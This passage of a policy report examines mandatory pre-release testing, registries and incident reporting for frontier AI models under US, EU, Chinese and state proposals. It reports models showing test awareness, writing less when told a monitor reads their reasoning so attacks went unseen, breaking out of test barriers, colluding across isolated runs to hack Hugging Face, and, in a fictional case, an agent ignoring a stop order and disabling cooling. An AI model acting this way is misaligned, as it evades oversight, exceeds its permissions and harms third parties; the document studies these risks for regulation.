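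More realistic tests should help. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, with Astra writing the final turn. A second model, asked to pick the real transcript from each pair, chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness visible in its reasoning doesn't seem to explain its better behaviour.

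Li and colleagues recommend reporting a model's awareness of being tested alongside every safety result. A regulator could go further and refuse to count good behaviour as a pass when such awareness is common. Apollo similarly judged that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days.

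### Safety margins and expiry

A test result can be out of date by the day the model is released. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The result therefore covered a version that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had only the company's word that the problem was fixed.

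Results also become outdated after release. A saved checkpoint doesn't become more capable by itself, but people find better prompts and tools for it, and newer models replace it. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 in six months, so a best horizon of 10 hours in January would rise to about 28 hours by July.

A *safety margin* is the gap between the score that triggers action and the score at which the danger begins. If the danger began at 40 hours and models were tested every six months, the trigger would have to be about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8). If weak elicitation might also hide half of a model's ability, the trigger should be about 7 hours. Such a margin will flag some harmless models, which is tolerable if the first consequence is further testing.

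The same reasoning gives an expiry date:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ upper bound of the result)

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If the danger level is 40 hours and time horizons double every four months, the result would remain valid for almost 16 months based on the central estimate, but only 11 months based on the upper end. Using the upper end is safer. By that rule, METR's most cautious-looking estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would not remain valid for any time, because its interval already reaches 40 hours.

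This calculation doesn't work for tests scored in percentages, since a score of 60 per cent can't double. For those tests, a regulator would have to estimate the pace from the scores of successive models.

A major change to a model can make even a recent test result useless. METR had judged that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating out of control. It extended that judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only after considering whether the model's architecture, training incentives or what it could act on had changed in ways that mattered for those risks. A result should therefore expire on a set date or at the first such change, whichever comes first.

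### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages and joined in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, but their cheating harmed a company that had no part in it.

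Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI had 10 live-internet incidents in 122 runs. At that rate, even 20 runs would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one incident. A law that made many providers run tests like these without controls would probably cause more break-ins.

These incidents and OpenAI's experiments suggest conditions for any mandatory test in which a model can act:

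- *No route to real systems.* The test should run offline with simulated services, and someone should check the isolation from inside before each batch of runs, since a wrong setting is easy to miss.
- *Several kinds of barrier.* Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses in its internal systems, including tools for running code and filtering network traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. A single barrier that held last year may not hold now.
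- *Separate runs.* Agents in different runs should share no storage, accounts or message channels. In a sample of Sol's hacking runs, 43 per cent included speculation about other agents.
- *Live monitoring of actions.* When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra often wrote less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw its actions caught them all. People must be on duty to stop the run.
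- *Explicit limits.* The instructions should state what is out of bounds. This greatly reduced Astra's out-of-scope attacks in AISI's test, but it didn't eliminate them.
- *Protection of the model.* Testers should encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, especially for a version trained not to refuse.
- *A plan for accidents.* Testers need complete logs, a way to shut everything down, and a duty to tell the victim and the regulator promptly.

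Strict isolation can make a test less realistic, and a model may detect that a website is fake. Testers should build better simulations rather than connect the model to the real internet. If a provider needs an outside laboratory to meet these conditions and none has room, the regulator should postpone the requirement.

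## From test results to a filing and a release decision

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from an alarming result. A law that makes tests part of a filing therefore has to specify who else runs the tests and who may delay a release because of the results.

### Who runs the tests

| Tester | Access to the model | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
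| The developer | Complete | High at the leading companies | None | Lowest, since it tests anyway |
| A paid compliance auditor | Records, staff and systems | Good on procedure, often weaker on biology or hacking | Limited, because the developer chooses and pays it | Moderate |
| A registered or licensed evaluator | Whatever the law guarantees | Depends on what officials demand for an entry or licence | Better if the developer can't choose it | High |
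| A state laboratory | By invitation, unless a law compels access | Depends heavily on pay | Independent of the developer, but not of the government | High, and mostly public |

Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028, and Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie says they will be annual. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would require similar audits nationally. Each year, a large developer would hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, though the developer could require it to read the records on site and restrict note-taking.

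A compliance audit doesn't show whether the promised tests were good enough. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add evaluators who judge the precautions themselves. It would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an evaluator would submit its benchmarks and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The evaluator would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't tone down the final text.

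An evaluator would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a good incentive, because an evaluator that approved everything would risk its business. The bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to careless verification.

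Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, under which evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would periodically assess both the companies and their models, and that the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. AB 1405, a California bill, is also built around a registry of AI auditors. Officials can use such a registry to identify the testers, but registration doesn't establish that they are able to test anything. An evaluator's entry could easily mislead customers, as an entry in the FDA's device registry can.

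Companies may also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its June Advanced AI Framework, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random, and pay them from a common industry fund. Random assignment would remove much of the problem, since an evaluator would gain nothing by being known as lenient. But the FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their evaluators, and the published accounts of Anthropic's October draft do not mention random assignment either.

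Government laboratories already test some American models before release, with the developers' consent. Anthropic says it submits its systems to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and to the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, which an executive order of 2 June had called for. The government is inviting companies to take part and can't compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Voluntary tests are a good way for officials to gain experience, but a company could decline when it expected a bad result. The framework also doesn't cover biological weapons.

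A state laboratory also needs steady funding. New York's evaluation centre is starting with 55 million dollars. A discussion draft in Congress in June would have given CAISI 100 million dollars a year, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Funding on that scale would let a laboratory hire people who would otherwise work for the developers and build the secure facilities that the most dangerous tests require.

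The best arrangement would probably use several of these testers. The developer would run the whole suite. An evaluator chosen by the regulator would repeat the tests that decide the outcome, and a state laboratory would keep the secret test items and run anything too dangerous for a private office.

### Who can stop a release

In June 2026, the US government took two models off the market without an AI law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the halt to 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. LawAI, a think tank, called this a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed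 to legislate. That seems right, because officials who consider a model dangerous will use whatever power they have, and a company is better off if a statute sets out in advance what could get its model banned and how the model could return to the market.

China's regulator can stop a release by withholding a registry entry, without having to prove anything. This gives the public the most protection when a mistake is irreversible, especially when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The company has the least protection, because it may never receive a formal decision to challenge.

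Under the FRONTIER Act, a release would go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The procedure would run as follows:

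1. The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.
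4. The developer may challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs.

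This would work fairly well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but badly for weights that people had already downloaded. The Secretary could act before release, but only if somebody warned him in time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to him, but developers wouldn't have to publish their test results until the day of release.

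Anthropic's October draft would give the final decision to a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, drawing on Politico's report, describes thresholds much like the FRONTIER Act's, 50 people or 1 billion dollars. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that identified such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no federal agency could suspend it on its own.

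The draft would also require developers to test their models and publish the findings. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

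A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to punish a company for political reasons, and after June Anthropic has an understandable interest in that protection. But "imminent" is a difficult standard to apply to a test result. If a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in one run out of five, the result shows that the model could help an attacker, but not that anyone is about to attack. A judge could reasonably conclude that the danger was serious but not imminent, and allow the release.

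The FRONTIER Act defines imminent catastrophic risk more loosely, as any that is "present or impending". A Secretary could therefore argue that a dangerous model on the market already poses such a risk.

As reported, the October draft lets the government block a model only for imminent risk. A better option, one of several in Anthropic's June framework, would let an agency act when a company had not completed the required reports, or when the evaluator lacked the skill, time or access to do its job. A judge can decide whether a company ran its tests much more easily than whether a catastrophe is imminent. These failures are also the natural grounds for refusing a registry entry, because the company can fix them by doing the work.

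### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | Testing | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | By the developer; licensed evaluators for the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | By the developer and registered evaluators | A federal judge | Circulated to lawmakers |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Government auditors could test products | Under discussion, possibly with the courts | No agreed bill |
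| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly incident reports and a working off-switch | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of automated AI research. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

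The measures under discussion in the Senate would go further on testing. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl, says that the senators were close to a bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. This account is second-hand, though it fits the company's preference for a narrow power.

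The Kill Switch Act is designed more for emergencies than for releases. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says the bill would let the government order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. According to Crowell & Moring, shutdown orders are tied to certain catastrophic incidents.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas should become law or whether a federal law should override state laws. President Trump prefers to let companies police themselves. A federal testing requirement is possible in 2027, but would probably need more Republican support than any of these proposals has so far.

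### One filing from start to finish

The company, model, scores and limits in the following example are fictional. Lowmoor AI wants to release a model called Heron 2 in a country whose law requires catastrophic-risk tests for large models and allows 30 working days for the whole procedure.

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| Months earlier | Lowmoor notifies the authority of a large training run |
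| 1 | Lowmoor fixes the checkpoint and files a test plan |
| 2–3 | The authority accepts or amends the plan |
| 4–8 | Lowmoor runs the screening tests |
| 9–18 | Lowmoor runs deeper tests where screening was positive |
| 4–23 | An independent evaluator has the model and repeats the decisive tests |
| 24–25 | Lowmoor submits its report, and the evaluator submits its own |
| 26–30 | The authority decides |

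On day 1, Lowmoor saves the exact version it intends to sell and sends the authority a hash, a short code calculated from the weights. If anyone alters the weights, the code changes, so officials can later check that the model on the market is the one Lowmoor tested. The test plan sets the version of the test suite, the tools and computing time the model will get, the number of runs, and how testers will count refusals and cheating. Lowmoor can't change the plan after seeing the scores.

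Screening uses question sets and short tasks. A module goes on to deeper tests unless the upper end of the 95 per cent range is below its screening line.

| Module | Screening result | Upper end of range | Screening line | Deeper tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 124 of 400 questions correct | 36 per cent | 50 per cent | No |
| Cyberattacks | 39 of 60 hacking puzzles solved | 77 per cent | 40 per cent | Yes |
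| Loss of control | No serious act in 300 simulated jobs | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | No |
| Automated AI research | 3 of 40 projects completed | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | No |

Heron 2 is mainly a programming model, and Lowmoor left most biology out of its training data, which explains the low score on weapons. A leading general model would probably need deeper tests in several modules, and its developer would need more time or staff.

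For the deeper cyber test, Lowmoor uses a version of Heron 2 trained not to refuse and has it attack a simulated company network 100 times. The law sets the danger threshold at success in 20 per cent of runs, with a safety margin that begins at 10 per cent. Heron 2 completes the attack 6 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 2 to 13 per cent, and because its upper end is above 10 per cent, the result falls within the margin.

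The evaluator, whom the authority picked at random from a licensed list, gives the model a better way of keeping notes during long attacks. The model then succeeds in 17 runs out of 100. The uncertainty range is 10 to 26 per cent, and its upper end is above the danger line. The authority uses the higher result because an attacker could give the model the same tools. Without an independent repeat, officials would have put Heron 2 in the wrong category, even though Lowmoor had done nothing dishonest.

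The evaluator then tests whether users can get at this ability. Under the law, safeguards are adequate if specialists can't find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. The evaluator's team finds one after 31 hours. Lowmoor repairs its filter by day 20, and five new specialists spend 20 hours each on it over the next three days without finding another. They also run the simulated attack 60 times through the finished product, and it never succeeds, which puts the upper bound on its success rate just under 5 per cent. The earlier results on the model's ability remain valid because Lowmoor changed only the filter, not the weights.

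The authority then applies a decision table that it published before anyone tested the model.

| Upper end of the range in the deeper test | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent (below the line) | The authority issues an entry | New tests after a year or a major change |
| 10 to 20 per cent (within the margin) | The authority issues an entry for a hosted service | New tests after six months; the weights stay private unless more runs bring the figure below 10 per cent |
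| Above 20 per cent, adequate safeguards | The authority issues an entry for a hosted service | New tests after three months; the developer monitors use, protects the weights and reports new jailbreaks |
| Above 20 per cent, inadequate safeguards | The authority refuses an entry and gives written reasons | The developer may repair the safeguards and file again, or appeal to a court |

On day 30, the authority registers Heron 2 as a hosted service, with new tests due in three months. If Lowmoor had wanted to publish the weights, the authority would have refused, because the filter wouldn't protect downloaded copies.

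Because officials can refuse release to the few models that reach the last row of the table, the system is a licence for those models and a registry with a testing duty for all others. To keep officials from using delay as an unofficial ban, the law should treat a filing as accepted if the result is below the danger line and officials have not responded by day 30. If the result is above the line, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

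Most of the evidence goes into a confidential annex:

- the scores for every run, including failed and discarded ones
- sample transcripts and the methods used to draw out the model's full ability
- the jailbreak, the repair and the second safeguard test
- the evaluator's disagreements with the developer
- the security around the weights and the tested versions

The most hazardous items, such as questions on weapons production, stay at the state laboratory, and the annex refers to them only by number. The FRONTIER Act is a useful model for the rest. It allows confidential annexes to its evaluators' reports and exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the public version must describe and justify any omissions.

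The public entry for Heron 2 would be short:

| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Lowmoor AI, Heron 2 |
| Tested checkpoint | The full hash of the weights |
| Test suite | Version 3, with an independent repeat |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Below the screening line |
| Cyberattacks | Above the danger line; safeguards adequate |
| Loss of control | Below the screening line |
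| Automated AI research | Below the screening line |
| Conditions | Hosted service only; new tests due in three months |

### Fitting it into existing systems

| System | What is already in place | Change needed to get the results before release | Change needed to refuse an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filing | A test report, officials' own trial of the product, and an entry they can withhold | New test modules in GB/T 45654, preferably as a mandatory standard | A written ground for refusal in Article 25 of the 2022 rules |
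| The EU's Model Report | Results for four named risks, and a public list of models | An earlier deadline, in the Code for signatories or in the AI Act for everyone | A new power in the AI Act to block a model before release |
| New York's portal | Entries for companies, an oversight office and an evaluation centre | Entries for models, and a duty to submit results | A new statutory power for the oversight office |

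China would need the least legal change, since the CAC could probably request the Heron 2 annex under its present informal procedure. With written rules, though, companies would know the pass mark and could contest a formal refusal. The authorities would also have to widen the trigger to cover strong models with little public reach.

In the EU, Lowmoor could reuse almost all of the annex as its Model Report. The earlier deadline is a modest change, but a power to refuse release would be a much larger one, because companies that now decide for themselves would need a licence for the most dangerous models. The Commission would also need enough staff to answer on time.

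New York has a portal and the Binghamton centre but hasn't linked them. An amendment could require each new model to have its own entry in the portal, with test results that the centre has checked. The Paypers reports that penalties under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue might treat these fines as a cost of doing business, so the threat of withholding an entry would matter more.

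Congress could prevent New York from doing any of this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including the disclosure of catastrophic-risk test results to a state. Courts would have to decide whether the word "new" exempts existing duties, but a later amendment adding tests to the portal would almost certainly be new. Trahan's revision would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so New York could still add the tests.

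### Should an entry depend on tests?

A minimal registry, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would record who the developers are and leave testing to other laws. A large developer that built or operated a frontier model without a current statement on file would face a penalty of 10,000 dollars a day. But the statement contains only the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill's evaluations and emergency orders work separately, so a company could have a valid entry while an evaluator was warning the government about its model.

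This separation has political advantages. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law. Passing a simple registry would achieve more than proposing a testing regime that fails, and legislators could add tests to the registry later. Supporters of testing can answer that legislators may consider the subject closed once they have passed something, and that New York enacted a registry that includes no test results.

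Companies object most readily to the delay. Thirty working days is six weeks, and if the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in that time. A company that waited while its rivals abroad did not could fall noticeably behind. Security teams would also have to wait for better tools to defend their networks. But careful developers already spend weeks testing before a release, so the extra delay might be closer to one or two weeks than six. Opponents would reply that the main problem is the fixed checkpoint, because a late improvement to the weights could restart the waiting period. The authority could allow small corrections after a brief repeat of the screening tests. Some delay would remain, which seems acceptable for a model that might help people attack hospitals or power grids.

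The shortage of testers is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal by OpenAI and concludes that most of what such a regime would need, including institutions to assess models, does not exist yet. If testing is mandatory and there are too few testers, models either wait in a queue, which amounts to a moratorium, or receive rushed approvals, which give the public false confidence.

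The number of specialists needed depends heavily on the number of models, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each filing occupies five specialists for all 30 days, or 150 days of work, and a specialist works 220 days a year. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover at most about 15 providers. If each filed four models a year, the work would take 9,000 days, or about 41 specialists. At the recent pace of China's filings, about 800 a year, testing every service in the same depth would take about 545 specialists, more than any government could find soon.

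A testing duty is therefore practical only for a small group of models. Its supporters can accept that limit and fund the work with fees, as the FRONTIER Act would for its registration system. They could also start with cyberattacks, where automated tests are most advanced, and add the other modules as laboratories open. Defenders of the minimal registry would answer that officials should build the laboratories first and make testing compulsory afterwards, but companies and universities have little reason to train testers for work that nobody has to buy. A better compromise is to pass the duty now and start each module once the authority certifies that there are enough qualified evaluators. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's evaluations would begin a year after the department first licensed an evaluator with room for clients.

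Both sides would worry about leaks, because an archive of jailbreaks, weapons questions and detailed accounts of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. A minimal registry avoids this danger by holding almost nothing. A testing regime can reduce it by leaving the hazardous material at the laboratory that used it, as in the Heron 2 filing, and by letting a few named officials read the rest in a secure room. The public entry also carries some risk, since thieves could use it to identify which models are worth stealing. It would add little to this risk for leading developers, which already publish similar findings in their system cards. For other developers, the authority could leave out the result for a particular module until the developer had improved its security.

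Filing would burden small companies most. A large company can assign twenty people to a filing, while a start-up might have only twenty employees. Large companies also have more influence over the rules, and suspicion is reasonable when a developer drafts the law that will govern it. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, although the usual way to protect small companies is to exempt them by revenue, as the FRONTIER Act and the state laws do. Free screening at a state laboratory would be fairer. Most small developers would have nothing more to do after screening, and officials would most need to know about the few whose models scored high.

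## Updates, incidents and withdrawal after release

A registry entry describes a model as it was when tested. After release, the developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools, customers may use it for untested tasks, and someone may find a way past its filters. The entry stays useful only if the provider must correct it and someone reexamines the test results after a serious accident.

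### Keeping an entry accurate

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year. This would take little effort and would reveal changes such as a new address or a larger model. It wouldn't necessarily produce new evidence about danger, because the proposal requires no particular tests and a developer could confirm an old result.

New York requires less. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the facts in the statement change materially. This schedule is adequate for the names, addresses and owners in the statement, but a test result would be far out of date after two years. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that period.

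New York and California require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Neither the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) nor the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) specifies how much modification is substantial. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides. A developer could set a high threshold and improve a model for months without publishing a new report.

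The EU's *Code of Practice* has the most developed rule. A company that has signed it must update its Model Report whenever its reasons for considering the risks acceptable have been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, a serious incident, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the old results. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold.

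A company must also update its reports on the most capable models it sells at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The exemption for unchanged models is too generous, because people keep finding better prompts and tools for them, and the AI Office depends on the company to notice the improvements. The six-month rule stops applying to an old model once the company sells several better ones, even if millions of people still use it.

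China's rules set precise deadlines for changing or cancelling a filing, but largely let providers decide which updates are "important" enough to require a new safety assessment.

### Which changes need new tests

A sensible rule would make the provider repeat the tests whose results the change could affect.

| Change | Level | What the provider should do before release |
|---|---|---|
| A major new round of training, or publication of the weights | Full | Run the whole suite |
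| Fine-tuning on biology, chemistry or hacking data | Partial | Repeat the matching capability module and the safeguard tests |
| New tools, or more computing time per answer | Partial | Repeat the modules on cyberattacks, loss of control and AI research |
| Other changes to the weights | Partial | Repeat the screening tests, and go deeper if a score rises |
| A new filter on the same weights | Partial | Repeat the safeguard tests |
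| A new interface, price or company address | Note | Correct the entry |

Fine-tuning is grouped with safeguard tests because it can weaken a model's refusals as well as add knowledge. The screening tests correspond to the "lighter-touch" evaluations in the *Code of Practice*, which signatories run at set points, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. Many of these tests are automatic, so a developer could run them on every new checkpoint, and should compare each score with that of the last fully tested version.

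Requiring a full test for every update would take much more of specialists' time than using a mix of full tests, partial tests and notes. Suppose that a full test takes 150 days of specialists' work, as in the earlier estimate, and a partial one takes 30. A developer that updates its model monthly would need 1,800 days a year if every update required a full test, which is more than eight specialists for one model. If one update required a full test, three required partial tests and eight required only notes, it would need 240 days, or about one specialist.

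Rules that require testing before release should make an exception for urgent repairs. If someone publishes a jailbreak on a Friday, the developer should be able to change its filter that evening and test the new filter the following week.

### What counts as an incident

New York and California use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), it covers four kinds of event:

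- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

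Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 casualties or 1 billion dollars in damage), so most attacks criminals carry out with a model's help would presumably not qualify either. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, and could count only as deception of the developer.

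The FRONTIER Act would handle incidents better. It also has four triggers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of them require no harm. Officials can still do something about stolen weights or a deceptive model if they hear about it before anyone is injured.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice* sets four deadlines for these reports, depending on the harm.

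| Rules | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Optional amendments |
| California | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | Optional amendments |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
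| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

The European deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In both states, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

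New York requires faster reporting than California, and its wording is better. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period begins once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone its report by prolonging its investigation. In California, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its engineers were certain.

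### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose Heron 2, the fictional model from the earlier filing, is large enough to fall under both state laws, and its developer, Lowmoor, has signed the EU Code. A data-centre company uses Heron 2 as an agent to maintain its software. One night the agent ignores an order to stop, uses a password it found to break into the building's control system, and turns off part of the cooling. A technician burns her hand on overheated equipment. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the data-centre company sends Lowmoor logs showing what the agent did.

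| Rules | Why the incident counts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Loss of control that caused bodily injury | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 March |
| California | Loss of control that caused bodily injury | Tuesday 16 March |

Lowmoor would report to New York first, but its report to the EU would be the most detailed. The state forms require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU report must also describe the harm, the chain of events and Lowmoor's response, with the root cause added later.

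If the technician had not burned her hand, Lowmoor would probably owe the two states nothing, because nobody would have been injured and Heron 2 deceived no one at Lowmoor. The European report would still be due on 6 March.

Suppose instead that a criminal uses a jailbroken Heron 2 to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the Code, Lowmoor would have five days to report the attack and ten to report the death. Neither state would necessarily require a report, because a person directed the model throughout and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. Yet the attack should make officials doubt an entry that says "safeguards adequate".

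### Reopening the test result

Lowmoor's entry puts Heron 2 below the screening line for loss of control, because it did nothing serious in 300 simulated jobs. The data-centre incident doesn't prove this result wrong, since 300 clean runs still allow a true rate of up to 1 per cent. The simulated jobs may also never have included an order to stop and a stray password. The authority needs to know how often Heron 2 behaves this way in conditions like the customer's, and it could find out as follows:

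1. The authority marks the loss-of-control result "under review" in the public entry.
2. The evaluator uses the logs to build a simulation of the customer's set-up.
3. The evaluator runs the registered checkpoint in it 200 times.
4. The authority applies the same pass rule as before, and changes the result or the conditions if necessary.

Suppose Heron 2 ignores the order and breaks in 9 times out of 200. The 95 per cent interval, about 2 to 8 per cent, extends well above the 2 per cent screening line, so Heron 2 now needs the deeper tests it originally skipped. Until those tests are finished, the authority could bar customers from connecting it to control systems without supervision. The authority should also add the simulation to the next version of the test suite, because other companies' models may do the same thing.

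The *Code of Practice* comes fairly close to this by treating serious incidents and near misses as grounds for updating a Model Report, even when they involve another company's similar model. The reporting rules in New York and California don't require the developer to repeat any test. Both states keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California's from 2027 and New York's from 2028. The operators of another data centre using Heron 2 might therefore never hear of the accident.

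McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to a mandatory incident database so that officials can match incidents to models. This would help most with minor accidents. Five customers might each report one that looks like bad luck, and officials would need the link to see that all five were using the same checkpoint.

A developer that knows reporting an incident will reopen its registry entry has a reason not to report it, so the penalty for not reporting must outweigh the burden of a new round of tests.

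### Fines, orders and removal

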